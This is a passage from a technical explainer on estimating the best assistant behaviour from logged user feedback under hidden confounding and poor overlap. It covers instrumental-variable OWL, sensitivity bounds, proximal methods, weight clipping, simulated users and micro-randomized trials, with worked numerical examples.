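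In this example, 320 of 1,000 experts have hard tasks, and the log doesn't record difficulty. As in the second truth of the last section, explanations please 40% of experts with hard tasks and 90% of those with easy ones, while short answers please 30% and 80%. When explanations are the default, everyone with a hard task keeps them and half of those with easy tasks switch to short answers. When short answers are the default, half of those with hard tasks switch to explanations and everyone else keeps short answers.

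| Default | Behaviour received | Users | Thumbs-up | Weight of each | Weighted thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Explanation | 330 | 217 | +4 | 868 |
| Explanation | Short answer | 170 | 136 | −4 | −544 |
| Short answer | Explanation | 80 | 32 | −4 | −128 |
| Short answer | Short answer | 420 | 296 | +4 | 1,184 |

Among users who received explanations, 61% gave a thumbs-up, against 73% for short answers, so ordinary OWL would choose short answers. Making explanations the default raises the share of users who get them from 16% to 66%, so δ is 0.5. Each thumbs-up therefore has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, which is negative if the user switched away from the default. The weights sum to 868 − 128 = 740 for explanations and 1,184 − 544 = 640 for short answers. Dividing by the 1,000 users gives the true rates of 74% and 64%.

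A negative weight again counts in favour of the other behaviour, so each thumbs-up supports the default under which it occurred, whatever the user switched to. The method selects explanations because 353 users liked the result under that default and 328 under the other.

The method needs five conditions:

- The instrument changes the behaviour.
- It affects the outcome only through the behaviour (the exclusion restriction).
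- It is unrelated to the hidden cause among users with the same recorded characteristics.
- Every user could have had either value of the instrument.
- The hidden cause does not alter both how strongly the instrument changes the behaviour and how much the behaviour helps. Formally, these two effects must be uncorrelated across values of the hidden cause within each context.

The example meets the last condition because the default changes the behaviour of half the users with hard tasks and half of those with easy tasks. The method can find the best rule without these shares being equal, but the weights also recovered the two rates because the shares are equal.

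Suppose instead that explanations help by 10 points on easy tasks and hurt by 10 points on hard ones, for an average gain of 3.6 points. If the default changes the behaviour of 60% of users with hard tasks but only 20% of the others, making explanations the default lowers the thumbs-up rate by about 0.6 points, so IV-OWL would choose short answers. Let γ(X,U) be the benefit of the behaviour and δ(X,U) the influence of the instrument for people with context X and hidden cause U. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) show in *On a necessary and sufficient identification condition of optimal treatment regimes* that IV-OWL finds the best rule if and only if, in every context, the average of γ(X,U) δ(X,U) has the same sign as the product of the two averages. Some correlation between benefit and influence is therefore harmless, and correlation even helps if the people who would benefit most from a treatment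 are the most likely to take it up.

Without the fifth condition, an instrument gives only a range. In the example, 217 of the 500 users who started with explanations received one and liked it. All or none of the 170 who switched away might have liked one too, so explanations would please between 43% and 77% of experts. The same reasoning gives 59% to 75% for short answers. The ranges overlap, so they don't determine which is better for experts. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) uses such ranges to find the rule with the best worst case when there are several treatments to choose from.

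Using an instrument also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 experts, the estimated 10-point advantage of explanations has a standard error of about 5.9 points, compared with 2.9 points if the coin toss had determined the behaviour itself. If the default changed the behaviour of a tenth of users instead of half, the 5.9-point standard error would be about five times as large.

When the conditions hold and the hidden cause is strong, the gain can still be large. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen's 2019 paper compared the methods using linear rules and simulated data from 500 people. In one scenario with a hidden confounder, OWL chose the right treatment for 42% of new patients and the instrumental version for 83%. Without confounding, both were right for about 88%.

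### Clinic preference in Parkinson's disease

Patients with Parkinson's disease who take levodopa often need a second drug when its effects start to wear off between doses. Doctors can add a dopamine receptor agonist or an MAO-B inhibitor, but have little guidance on which suits which patient. *An application of weighted support vector machines to individualized second-line therapy selection* (Pham, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applied OWL and IV-OWL to this choice. The data came from two earlier trials of other drugs, in which clinicians chose the second drug themselves. Only 12% of patients started it on the day of a clinic visit, so doctors may have acted on symptoms that were not recorded at any visit.

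The researchers used each clinic's preference as the instrument. To measure it, they fitted a model of which drug patients received, with a separate intercept for each clinic, and split the clinics at the median. They analysed 84 patients who started the second drug within 90 days of a visit, and 121 who started within 180 days. The outcome was the yearly change in a motor score that runs from 0 to 108.

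| Rule | Gain over actual care, 84 patients (95% interval) | Gain over actual care, 121 patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| IV-OWL | 1.18 (−13.02 to 15.38) | 1.10 (−7.82 to 10.02) |
| OWL | −3.11 (−22.23 to 16.01) | −3.00 (−16.44 to 10.44) |
| MAO-B inhibitor for everyone | 0.60 (−10.48 to 11.68) | −0.02 (−7.42 to 7.38) |

Pham and colleagues conclude that IV-OWL did better than OWL, which they find reasonable given the likely confounding. But every interval includes zero, and the intervals are far wider than the differences between the rules. IV-OWL tended to give men the MAO-B inhibitor, while OWL tended to give them the agonist, but no coefficient in either rule was statistically distinguishable from zero.

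The instrument may also be invalid. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that clinics differ in how they assess and manage patients, which could affect motor scores directly and violate the exclusion restriction. The trials ran at 45 and 65 sites, so each clinic probably had few patients. If the researchers estimated the preferences from these same patients, each patient's own treatment helped determine her instrument, which can bring the confounding back. The estimates of the rules' values rely on the same instrument, so they are not an independent check. The study shows that IV-OWL is practical but provides almost no evidence that the method chooses better drugs.

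### Would a randomized default qualify?

A default set by coin toss is a better instrument than a clinic's preference, because the coin toss makes the default unrelated to anything about the user and the log records how many users keep it. An operator that has tested two defaults against each other already has such an instrument in its old logs.

The exclusion restriction is the weak point, because having to change a setting can annoy people. In the example, 170 users switched away from explanations and 80 switched away from short answers. If switching lowered their thumbs-up rate by 30 percentage points, the explanation default would have 302 thumbs-up and the short-answer default would have 304. IV-OWL would then choose short answers, although explanations are still the better behaviour.

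For many operators this doesn't matter, because what they control is the default. They can treat the default as the behaviour and run ordinary OWL on it, with a propensity of 0.5. Any annoyance a default causes then counts as part of its effect, so no exclusion restriction is necessary. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that, under the exclusion restriction, the same calculation also finds the best rule for compliers, the people who would accept either default, provided that nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is. The calculation doesn't require a record of which behaviour each user ended up with. An operator needs the value of the behaviour itself only for other decisions, such as whether to remove the switch.

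A default can also set something continuous, such as the length of an answer. Two defaults are not enough to determine the whole curve that relates length to outcome, because many curves fit the same data. *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments* (Lin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that the operator can still find a safe direction for a small change. The paper assumes that the outcome is g(x) + U, where x is the length, g is the unknown curve, and U is a hidden cause that can raise or lower outcomes but cannot change the effect of length.

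Among all curves consistent with the instrument, their method picks the curve h with the smallest average squared slope. The operator then makes answers slightly longer where h rises and slightly shorter where it falls, in proportion to its slope. For a small change, the gain is proportional to E[ g′(x) h′(x) ]. Any mixture of h and g also fits the data, so moving from h towards g cannot reduce the average squared slope. This means that E[ h′(x) (g′(x) − h′(x)) ] ≥ 0, and therefore

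E[ g′(x) h′(x) ] ≥ E[ h′(x)² ] ≥ 0

The more common choice, the curve with the smallest average squared height, can lead to harmful changes. If the instrument provides too little information, h is flat and the method recommends no change. The guarantee covers only small adjustments to current lengths, not a completely new rule.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

An operator with no instrument can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the decision. Let p̃ be the propensity estimated from the log and p the true propensity once the hidden cause is taken into account. The odds of a behaviour are p/(1 − p). A sensitivity model limits how far the true odds can differ from the recorded ones:

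1/L ≤ [ p/(1 − p) ] / [ p̃/(1 − p̃) ] ≤ L

If L is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) use L to bound each user's weight. Since 1/p = 1 + (1 − p)/p, the part of the weight above 1 is the inverse of the odds p/(1 − p). If the recorded weight is w = 1/p̃, the true weight lies between 1 + (w − 1)/L and 1 + L(w − 1).

In the original log, 200 experts got explanations and 100 liked them. Their recorded weight is 5, so their true weights lie between 1 + 4/L and 1 + 4L. The 200 weights must also add up to 1,000, because these users stand for all the experts. Explanations look best if the 100 dissatisfied users have the lowest possible weight, which gives them a total of 100 + 400/L. That leaves 900 − 400/L for the satisfied users, so the true rate is at most

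0.9 − 0.4/L

Short answers went to 800 experts, of whom 240 were dissatisfied, with a recorded weight of 1.25. They look worst if the dissatisfied users have the highest possible weight, 1 + 0.25L. This leaves 1,000 − 240 − 60L for the satisfied users, so the true rate is at least

0.76 − 0.06L

This second formula holds up to L = 7/3. Beyond that, the satisfied users' weight would fall below its minimum, so the bound becomes 0.56 + 0.14/L.

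| L | Explanations for experts | Short answers for experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 1.25 | 42% to 58% | 68.5% to 71.2% |
| 5/3 | 34% to 66% | 66% to 72.4% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 59.5% to 74.5% |

The ranges first touch at L = 5/3, where both include 66%. For smaller L, short answers are better for experts whatever the hidden cause is. The second truth of the last section requires L = 4, because the recorded odds of an explanation are 1 to 4, while the true odds are 1 to 1 for hard tasks and 1 to 16 for easy ones. Kallus and Zhou define the true propensity by the potential outcome instead of the hidden cause, which lowers the L needed for the same case to 2.5. The bounds are the same under either definition.

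The log doesn't reveal the right L, but a recorded characteristic can give a sense of scale. Without a column for expertise, the odds of an explanation would appear even for everyone, when they are really 4 to 1 for novices and 1 to 4 for experts. A hidden cause as influential as expertise would therefore need L = 4. By this standard, a conclusion that fails at L = 5/3 is fragile. The novices' result is slightly more fragile because their two ranges touch at L = 1.5, although the recorded rates differ by 20 points in both groups.

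### Rules that guard against the worst case

Kallus and Zhou use these ranges to learn a rule. They compare each candidate with a baseline, usually current practice, and choose the rule whose gain over the baseline is largest under the least favourable weights:

maximize over d: minimum over allowed weights of [ V(d) − V(baseline) ]

If the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen rule's worst-case gain cannot be negative, because keeping the baseline always gains zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that if the operator also chose L large enough, the rule is no worse than the baseline in reality, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as n^(−1/2).

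Unlike in ordinary OWL, the result depends on the baseline. With L = 1.6 and the bounds above, an operator who now gives everyone explanations would switch experts to short answers, for a guaranteed gain of 1.4 points among them, and so arrive at the tailored rule. An operator who now gives everyone short answers would change nothing, because explanations could be 2.5 points worse for novices. With L = 2, neither operator would change anything. The method therefore suits an operator who would rather miss an improvement than make the assistant worse.

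Kallus and Zhou tested the approach on hormone therapy after menopause. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the hormone arm of the parallel randomized trial early because heart disease was more common in that arm. In partly simulated data based on the two studies, rules learned in the usual way from the observational data did harm, while the cautious method could improve on the baseline.

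Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) later made the method more precise in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. They point out that searching over weights and rules at the same time is unstable. They derive a formula for the tightest possible bound on a rule's value, so the software only has to search over rules. The formula also works for more than two treatments. Their estimator did better than the earlier methods on synthetic and real data.

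When the ranges overlap, an operator can also limit the loss by randomizing. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies rules that minimize the largest possible regret, the shortfall from the best available rule. At L = 4, explanations could be up to 20.5 points better for experts than short answers, or up to 54.5 points worse. If a share q of experts gets explanations, the average shortfall is at most 20.5(1 − q) points in the first case and 54.5q in the second. These limits are equal at q = 27%, where both are about 15 points, whereas giving every expert a short answer could lose up to 20.5 points. An assistant that randomizes would also produce a new log with known propensities, which could show whether explanations or short answers are better for experts.

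### Proximal methods

Proximal methods are meant to correct for the hidden cause using two indirect measurements of it, called proxies. *Optimal Treatment Regimes for Proximal Causal Learning* (2022) sorts the recorded variables into common causes of treatment and outcome, treatment-side proxies, and outcome-side proxies.

Suppose the hidden cause is again the difficulty of the task, and the router's inputs are lost. The log still has a rough flag F from an early classifier, which marked each question as hard or easy and influenced the router. It also has W, which records whether the user had already tried the task and failed before asking. The method requires the following:

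- The flag has no connection to the rating except through difficulty and the behaviour served. This would fail if users could see the flag.
- Neither the flag nor the behaviour affects W, and W has no connection to either except through difficulty. This would fail if the router also read W.
- Both measurements vary enough with the hidden cause. Two yes-or-no measurements can correct for a hidden cause with two states, but not for one with ten.

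The log of 1,000 experts might then look like this:

| Behaviour | Flag | Users | Had tried and failed | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Hard | 160 | 74% | 45% |
| Explanation | Easy | 40 | 44% | 70% |
| Short answer | Hard | 200 | 50% | 55% |
| Short answer | Easy | 600 | 26% | 75% |

The rows add up to the usual raw rates of 50% for explanations and 70% for short answers. The method looks for a function h, called the outcome bridge, that satisfies

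E[ R | F, A, X ] = E[ h(W, A, X) | F, A, X ]

and then estimates the value of a rule as V(d) = E[ h(W, d(X), X) ]. With a yes-or-no W, this means drawing a straight line through two points for each behaviour. Among experts who got explanations, the thumbs-up rate rises by 25 points as the share with a failed attempt falls by 30. Among all experts that share is 39.2%, which is 4.8 points below the second row, so the line gives 70% + 4% = 74%. For short answers, 39.2% is 13.2 points above the last row, and the line gives 75% − 11% = 64%. Both are the true rates.

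A second function, the treatment bridge, replaces the inverse propensity, so a classifier can learn from weights much like those of OWL. Qi, Miao and Zhang (2021) developed several such classification methods in *Proximal Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes Under Unmeasured Confounding*. They found that an analyst can learn rules with potentially higher value by accepting more untestable assumptions.

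The conditions for proximal methods are harder to defend than those for a randomized default. If experts also differ in how much they like short answers, and the log does not record this, measurements of difficulty will not correct for it. The estimates are also noisy. The 70% in the second row comes from 40 users, so its standard error is about 7 points. Proximal methods are therefore most plausible when the operator can no longer add data to an old log but engineers remember well enough which information the router used.

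*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines proxies and instruments from several datasets, none of which would be enough alone. The method chooses the policy with the best worst-case value, given the remaining statistical uncertainty. An operator with logs from several products might use it, but the evidence so far consists of theorems and numerical experiments.

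### A small experiment beside a large log

An operator who can still reach users can randomize the behaviour for some of them. For choosing which language model to use, Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining such an experiment with replays. They separate what a model writes from how users judge the text. Replays show what a model writes without involving any users, so the operator needs the experiment only to learn how users judge it.

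Let M be the text and r(x, m) the average outcome in the experiment for text m in context x. Their theorem states that the value of model a in context x is

q(x, a) = E[ r(x, M) ], with M drawn from replays of model a on x

Suppose the experiment shows that concise summaries please 70% of readers and long ones 60%. If replays show that one model writes concisely 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, their values are 69% and 62%. Every rating in the experiment therefore helps estimate both models' values. The theorem does not use the log.

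The theorem requires the experiment to randomize the model. Replays must produce the same texts as real use, and only kinds of text that also occurred in the experiment. A given user must judge a given text the same way however the model was chosen, and the experiment's contexts must be typical of those the operator cares about. The model must affect the outcome only through its text, an assumption that would fail for a slow reasoning model if users dislike waiting.

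The last assumption is that the text depends on the user only through the recorded context. This is reasonable for a single reply, but Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that it generally fails over several turns. A user who likes concise prose will ask for a shorter version, so the later text reflects her taste as well as the model. The ratings of concise texts then come disproportionately from people who like them, even in the experiment. Replays have a further problem, because the operator doesn't know how the user would have responded to another model. Comparing the randomized groups directly remains valid in long conversations but needs more users.

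Jin and Syrgkanis tested several estimators on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles, which a language model then scored. They measured regret, here how far the chosen model's score fell below the best model's on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pooling fits a single model of the scores to the log and the experiment together, and uses the experiment to decide how much weight to give the log.

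| Logged cases | Randomized cases | Experiment only | Log only | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

With 20 randomized cases, the experiment alone did worse than pooling, and with 200 it did slightly better. But the log alone did as well as pooling with 2,000 cases and nearly as well with 20,000, so its confounding did little harm in this test. The researchers also built both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored summaries. We can therefore learn little from these results about a badly misleading log, such as the experts' log, where the raw rates favour the wrong behaviour by 20 points.

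Two hundred randomized users may also be too few to choose between two behaviours. If half of 200 experts got explanations and half got short answers, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, while the true difference is 10 points. With 1,000 experts, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Many assistants have that many users in a day, so for a current product a simple experiment will often be easier than the other methods here.

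### Why simulated users do not supply the randomization

One shortcut is to have a language model play the users as well as the assistant. The operator describes a persona, such as a 30-year-old man, and exposes identical copies of him to two versions of the assistant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is an observational study, even though it looks like a perfect experiment.

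A short description leaves most of a person's traits open, and the language model simulating that person fills them in from everything in the conversation, including the behaviour under test. If a health coach talks technically about training, the simulated man may become a serious athlete, while talk in general terms may make him someone less active. Let s be the description, u the traits it leaves out, and a the behaviour. A real experiment averages outcomes over P(u | s), which is the same for both behaviours, but the simulation averages them over P(u | a, s), which can differ between behaviours.

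A simulator trained on the experts' log could reproduce the error the operator wants to avoid. In the second truth, 80% of experts who got explanations had hard tasks, compared with 20% of those who got short answers. A simulator that learned this pattern would treat a task as more likely to be hard when the expert gets an explanation. Its simulated experts would then like explanations 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of the time and short answers 70% of the time, as in the confounded log.

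Lin and colleagues looked for such drift by asking simulated users about traits the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. In one test the users answered opinion surveys after a leading statement, and in others they discussed a book or film with an assistant that praised or criticized it. The answers about these traits differed, often substantially, between the two conditions for most of the language models.

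Adding details to the persona reduced the drift in many cases, though for some models it hardly decreased. Details specific to the question under study reduced it more reliably than general ones such as income and education, which sometimes increased it. The estimated effects changed as the researchers added the first details and then levelled off, but this doesn't prove that the bias was gone.

This criticism does not apply to the replays in Jin and Syrgkanis's method, because there the operator reruns the assistant's own model on a stored prompt, and that model is the source of the text. No comparable copy of the user exists. Simulated users can help an operator find faults in a new behaviour before launch, but their ratings cannot replace those of real users for whom the assistant's behaviour was chosen at random.

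## Behaviours that some users never received

Suppose an assistant gives every novice an explanation, but for experts it chooses at random between an explanation and a short answer. The log records who is a novice, so nothing hidden influences the choice. But no novice in the log got a short answer, so the operator has no evidence of how novices would respond to one.

Suppose all 1,000 novices received explanations, which pleased 600 of them, and the experts' rows are the same as in the original log. If short answers would please 40% of novices, giving everyone short answers has a true value of 55%. The weighted estimate is only 35% (700/2,000), because the experts supply 700 weighted thumbs-up and the novices supply none. A log a hundred times as large would give the same estimate. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the size of this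 bias equals the part of the rule's average outcome that would come from choices the logging policy never made. Here that is 20 points (400/2,000).

The estimate is too low only because a missing thumbs-up counts as zero. If the operator codes a thumbs-up as 0 and its absence as −1, the same calculation gives −300/2,000, which corresponds to a thumbs-up rate of 85% and makes short answers for everyone look like the best rule. OWL requires outcomes of zero or more, so it has the opposite bias, towards whatever novices already get. Self-normalized weights give 70%, which is the experts' rate, and none of these estimates contains any information about how novices would rate short answers.

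### Fixed rules on recorded inputs

Fixed rules are common in deployed software. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large industrial systems often avoid random choice because it is inefficient and risky when there are many possible actions. An assistant that sends every question above some difficulty score to a slower model also follows a fixed rule.

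A column for difficulty would have corrected the confounding in the experts' log, but no extra column can fix this problem, because the log doesn't contain the needed comparison.

Recording more characteristics can make overlap worse. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that having more characteristics makes hidden confounding less likely but also makes the treatment easier to predict. If every propensity lies between 0.1 and 0.9, no classifier can guess the treatment correctly more than 90% of the time. The same condition also limits how much the two treatment groups can differ. If the groups are equally large and the characteristics are unrelated to each other, the gap between the groups' means, averaged over m characteristics, is at most 2.67/√m standard deviations, which is 0.27 for 100 characteristics and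 0.027 for 10,000. An operator who did not randomize would rarely have groups that similar.

Tanaka and colleagues found a method that works for ranked lists even when the old system followed a fixed rule, because users' clicks supply some randomness. In their example, the old system always puts one item last, where 20% of users click it, and 48% would click it under the new system. Each logged click on that item therefore counts 2.4 times. The method assumes that a click's value depends only on the item and the user's recorded context, not on the other items in the list. An assistant that suggests several follow-up questions might use this method, but one that sends a single reply cannot.

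### Small probabilities and effective sample size

A behaviour with a small but positive propensity causes no bias, but its estimate is noisy. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate μ and a constant propensity p, the standard error of the weighted estimate from n conversations is

√( (μ/p − μ²) / n )

Suppose an operator randomizes 5% of traffic evenly between two behaviours and applies a fixed rule to the rest. The rarer behaviour has a probability of 0.025 and a weight of 40. If it succeeds 50% of the time, the operator needs about 200,000 conversations, 5,000 of them with the rarer behaviour, to estimate its success rate with a standard error of one percentage point. With self-normalized weights, the operator would need about 100,000. These figures apply to each subgroup, so if novices are a tenth of all users, the operator needs ten times as much traffic to get an equally precise estimate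 for them.

The effective sample size summarizes how much unequal weights cost. For weights w₁ to w_n it is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the original log, 1,000 users received explanations, 800 with a weight of 1.25 and 200 with a weight of 5. Their weights sum to 2,000 and their squared weights sum to 6,250, so the effective sample size is 640. The self-normalized estimate for "explanations for everyone" is about as precise as the average of 640 equally weighted users. For the tailored rule, all 1,600 matching users have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,600.

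A large effective sample size doesn't show that the log covers the rule. In the log without short answers for novices, the rule "short answers for everyone" matches 800 experts with equal weights. Its effective sample size is therefore 800, even though none of those users is a novice. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same problem when the logged actions were whole replies. They compared five language model policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using scores from GPT-5 as the outcome. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

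Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to low coverage, where coverage is the share of logged replies that are typical of the new policy. Coverage was between 19% and 49% for policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, and they advise against relying on a log when coverage is below 70%. Writing new replies and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly. They think weighting may still be usable for short outputs and for choices among tools, which resemble a menu of behaviours.

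### Weights over many turns

The analyst multiplies the propensities of a conversation's turns to estimate the value of a plan for the whole conversation. The table shows the weight of a conversation that follows one sequence of behaviours, and how many such conversations a log of a million would contain on average.

| Turns | Weight at 0.5 per turn | Matches per million | Weight at 0.2 per turn | Matches per million |
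|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500,000 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 31,250 | 3,125 | 320 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 977 | 9,765,625 | 0.1 |

With ten turns and five equally likely behaviours, the operator would need about 9.8 million conversations to expect a single match. With only two behaviours, the operator would still need about 5.1 million conversations to get a standard error of one percentage point at a 50% success rate using plain weights.

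Large ratios also disrupt training. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) examines a failed run in which a 7-billion-parameter model was learning to search over several turns. Errors in the model's value estimates and growing variance destabilized the updates, and after 250 steps the model increasingly failed to follow the required output format. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids weights by learning a simulator of the environment and running the new policy inside it. The simulator's predictions of what follows behaviours missing from the log are still guesses.

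An operator can also estimate only what happens if the assistant changes its behaviour at one turn and then continues as usual. The weight then depends only on that turn's propensity. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated their health coach turn by turn in this way, and did not claim an unbiased estimate of its value over whole conversations.

### Clipping

Analysts often clip large weights, replacing every weight above a cap with the cap. In the original log, the 80 novices who liked a short answer count five times each, which gives the estimate of 40%. With a cap of 2, they count twice each, and the estimate falls to 160/1,000, or 16%. Clipping lowers the standard error from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, but it makes the estimate 24 points too low.

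This error does not change the rule, because explanations really are better for novices. The result is worse in the reversed log, where the logging policy gave explanations to only 200 novices.

| Log of 1,000 novices | Behaviour | Propensity | Estimate | Estimate with weights capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation | 0.8 | 60% | 60% |
| Original | Short answer | 0.2 | 40% | 16% |
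| Reversed | Explanation | 0.2 | 60% | 24% |
| Reversed | Short answer | 0.8 | 40% | 40% |

In both logs, the rule with the cap gives novices the behaviour that the logging policy usually gave them. A cap of M multiplies the estimate for a behaviour with propensity p by Mp whenever Mp is below 1, so the estimates for the rarest behaviours shrink the most.

Residual weights reduce the damage from clipping, because clipping then pulls a rare behaviour's estimate towards the midpoint instead of zero. With a midpoint of 50% and a cap of 2, the residual weights in the reversed log sum to +40 for explanations and −100 for short answers, so the rule still picks explanations. A high cap also does little harm if few weights reach it. Ozolcer and Bae's cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of their weights. But as Sachdeva and colleagues stress, no cap helps with a behaviour whose propensity is zero, since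 there is no weight to clip.

### Pessimism

Pessimistic learning deliberately lowers the estimates for rare behaviours, which clipping does as a side effect. It ranks behaviours by a cautious estimate, such as the estimated rate minus two standard errors, so the penalty grows with the uncertainty.

Suppose 990 novices got explanations and 60% liked them, while ten got short answers and seven liked them. Choosing the behaviour with the highest rate would switch novices to short answers. Subtracting two standard errors, about 3 points for explanations and 29 for short answers, gives cautious estimates of 57% and 41%, so the rule keeps explanations. If 40% of novices actually like short answers, seven or more in a group of ten will like them about 5% of the time by chance. An operator with a hundred such subgroups should therefore expect short answers to look better by chance in about five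 of them.

This kind of pessimism protects against chance, unlike the worst-case method of Kallus and Zhou, which protects against a hidden cause. Aouali combines it with a smooth way of shrinking large weights and derives a guarantee for the learned policy that can also serve as the training objective. Pessimism works badly when the rare behaviour is the better one, because the policy keeps avoiding it and the next log contains as little evidence about it as the last.

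### Staying where the log has data

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn from a log with missing behaviours. One is to forbid any behaviour that the logging policy gave zero probability in the user's context. This removes the bias, but the assistant must then compute what the logging policy would have done for every new user. After several rounds of learning, it must do this for a chain of earlier policies.

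Another option is to fill the gaps with predicted outcomes, but the results are only as good as the predictions. In the log where every novice got an explanation, the share of experts pleased was 20 percentage points higher with short answers than with explanations. A model that assumes the same difference for everyone predicts that short answers would please 80% of novices, but the true figure is 40%.

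They most recommend considering only rules that seldom choose unsupported behaviours. A rule's average weight can be used to estimate how often it makes such choices, because in large samples the average equals 1 minus their share. For "short answers for everyone" it is 0.5, since the log supports the rule's choice only for experts. An average weight well below 1 can therefore mean that the log doesn't cover the rule, whereas one well above 1 was earlier a sign that a rule was copying the log.

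An analyst can also exclude users for whom one behaviour was too unlikely and learn a rule for the rest. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) does this for systems that randomize for some people and follow a fixed rule for others. It keeps a context if the system chose both actions in contexts close to it, as happens next to a threshold in the fixed rule. The operator then has to keep the current behaviour for the excluded users or collect new data about them.

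### When the context is a long text

Conversations contain so much detail that a flexible model can often identify which behaviour each user received, even if the assistant chose almost at random. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on a single hidden trait, with good overlap. When they estimated propensities from many sparse, word-like features related to that trait, many estimates fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, and adding features produced more of these extreme estimates. More data can help in this case because only the estimates are extreme, but it would not help if the true propensities were zero.

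Zhang and Cai address this by keeping only the words needed to adjust for confounding. They fit two models to the selected words, one predicting the treatment and the other the outcome, and check whether the models' errors are related. If they are, the selection has lost important information. Unrelated errors are consistent with a good selection but don't prove it.

Sometimes the text reveals which behaviour was chosen. An operator might choose explanations by adding "explain step by step" to the prompt, and later estimate propensities from stored text that includes this instruction. Every estimate would then be close to 0 or 1. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives a bound. If the best possible classifier predicts the behaviour from the text with error rate e, at most a share e/α of the texts have propensities between α and 1 − α. With an error rate of 1%,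 at most a tenth of the texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

They recommend masking the words that reveal the behaviour before a model turns the text into numbers. Removing everything that predicts the behaviour would go too far, because it would also remove confounders. For an assistant, the operator should use the text from before the behaviour was chosen, without the added instruction.

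### Randomizing on purpose

The most reliable way to get overlap is to randomize among behaviours that would all be acceptable for the user and store the probabilities. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, did this with a small language model that picks from a list of K options. The model followed its own probabilities 90% of the time and chose uniformly at random otherwise, so every option had a probability of at least 0.1/K. For two options, the minimum is 0.05 and the largest possible weight is 20. Weighting did not improve results on this log, where the feedback came from known labels and an outcome model could fit it well. But Yuan notes that the log does not constrain estimates for options the system never takes, so an outcome model also needs variation in the logged choices.

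Mobile health researchers have a standard design for such randomization, the micro-randomized trial. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes it as a trial in which a system randomizes the same person repeatedly, often several times a day, with fixed probabilities. The analyst then compares the outcomes that shortly follow each decision. Because each person contributes many decisions, the trial can be informative with few participants.

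Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, ran a micro-randomized trial with 25 psychotherapy students who practised on patients played by a language model. After each of 171 practice sessions, the system chose one of four review activities, each with a 25% probability. The activities came with or without AI feedback, and asked students to reflect on either the whole session or particular things they had said. Students rated how much they learned on a scale of 1 to 7.

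| Review activity | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| No feedback, whole session | 4.61 |
| No feedback, particular remarks | 4.06 |
| AI feedback, whole session | 4.66 |
| AI feedback, particular remarks | 5.90 |

Equal randomization gives an average rating of about 4.8, which is about 1.1 points per practice lower than if students had always received the best-rated activity. This loss is noticeable, but nobody knew beforehand which activity would be rated best. The estimate is rough because students rated only 91 practices, and the 95% interval for the best-rated activity's advantage over the first activity runs from 0.29 to 2.29. The best-rated activity was also followed by less use of strong questions in the next session, so ratings may not capture all of its benefit or harm.

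In other trials, the main drawback of a notification is that it interrupts the user. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) randomized 287 people with high blood pressure four times a day, with a 25% chance of a notification each time. Participants got about one notification a day for up to six months. The notifications had no detectable effect on steps in the next hour or on low-salt food choices in the next day, although the dietary notifications nearly doubled use of the app within the hour.

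Choosing at random may also leave users little worse off than the alternatives would. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 60-day programme of text messages in which one group got randomly chosen tips, another got tips chosen by a learning algorithm, and a third got none. Symptoms of depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Each day, people in the random group had a 1/7 chance of getting each of six types of tip and a 1/7 chance of getting no tip. No type raised mood by more than 0.06 points on average, on a scale of 1 to 9.

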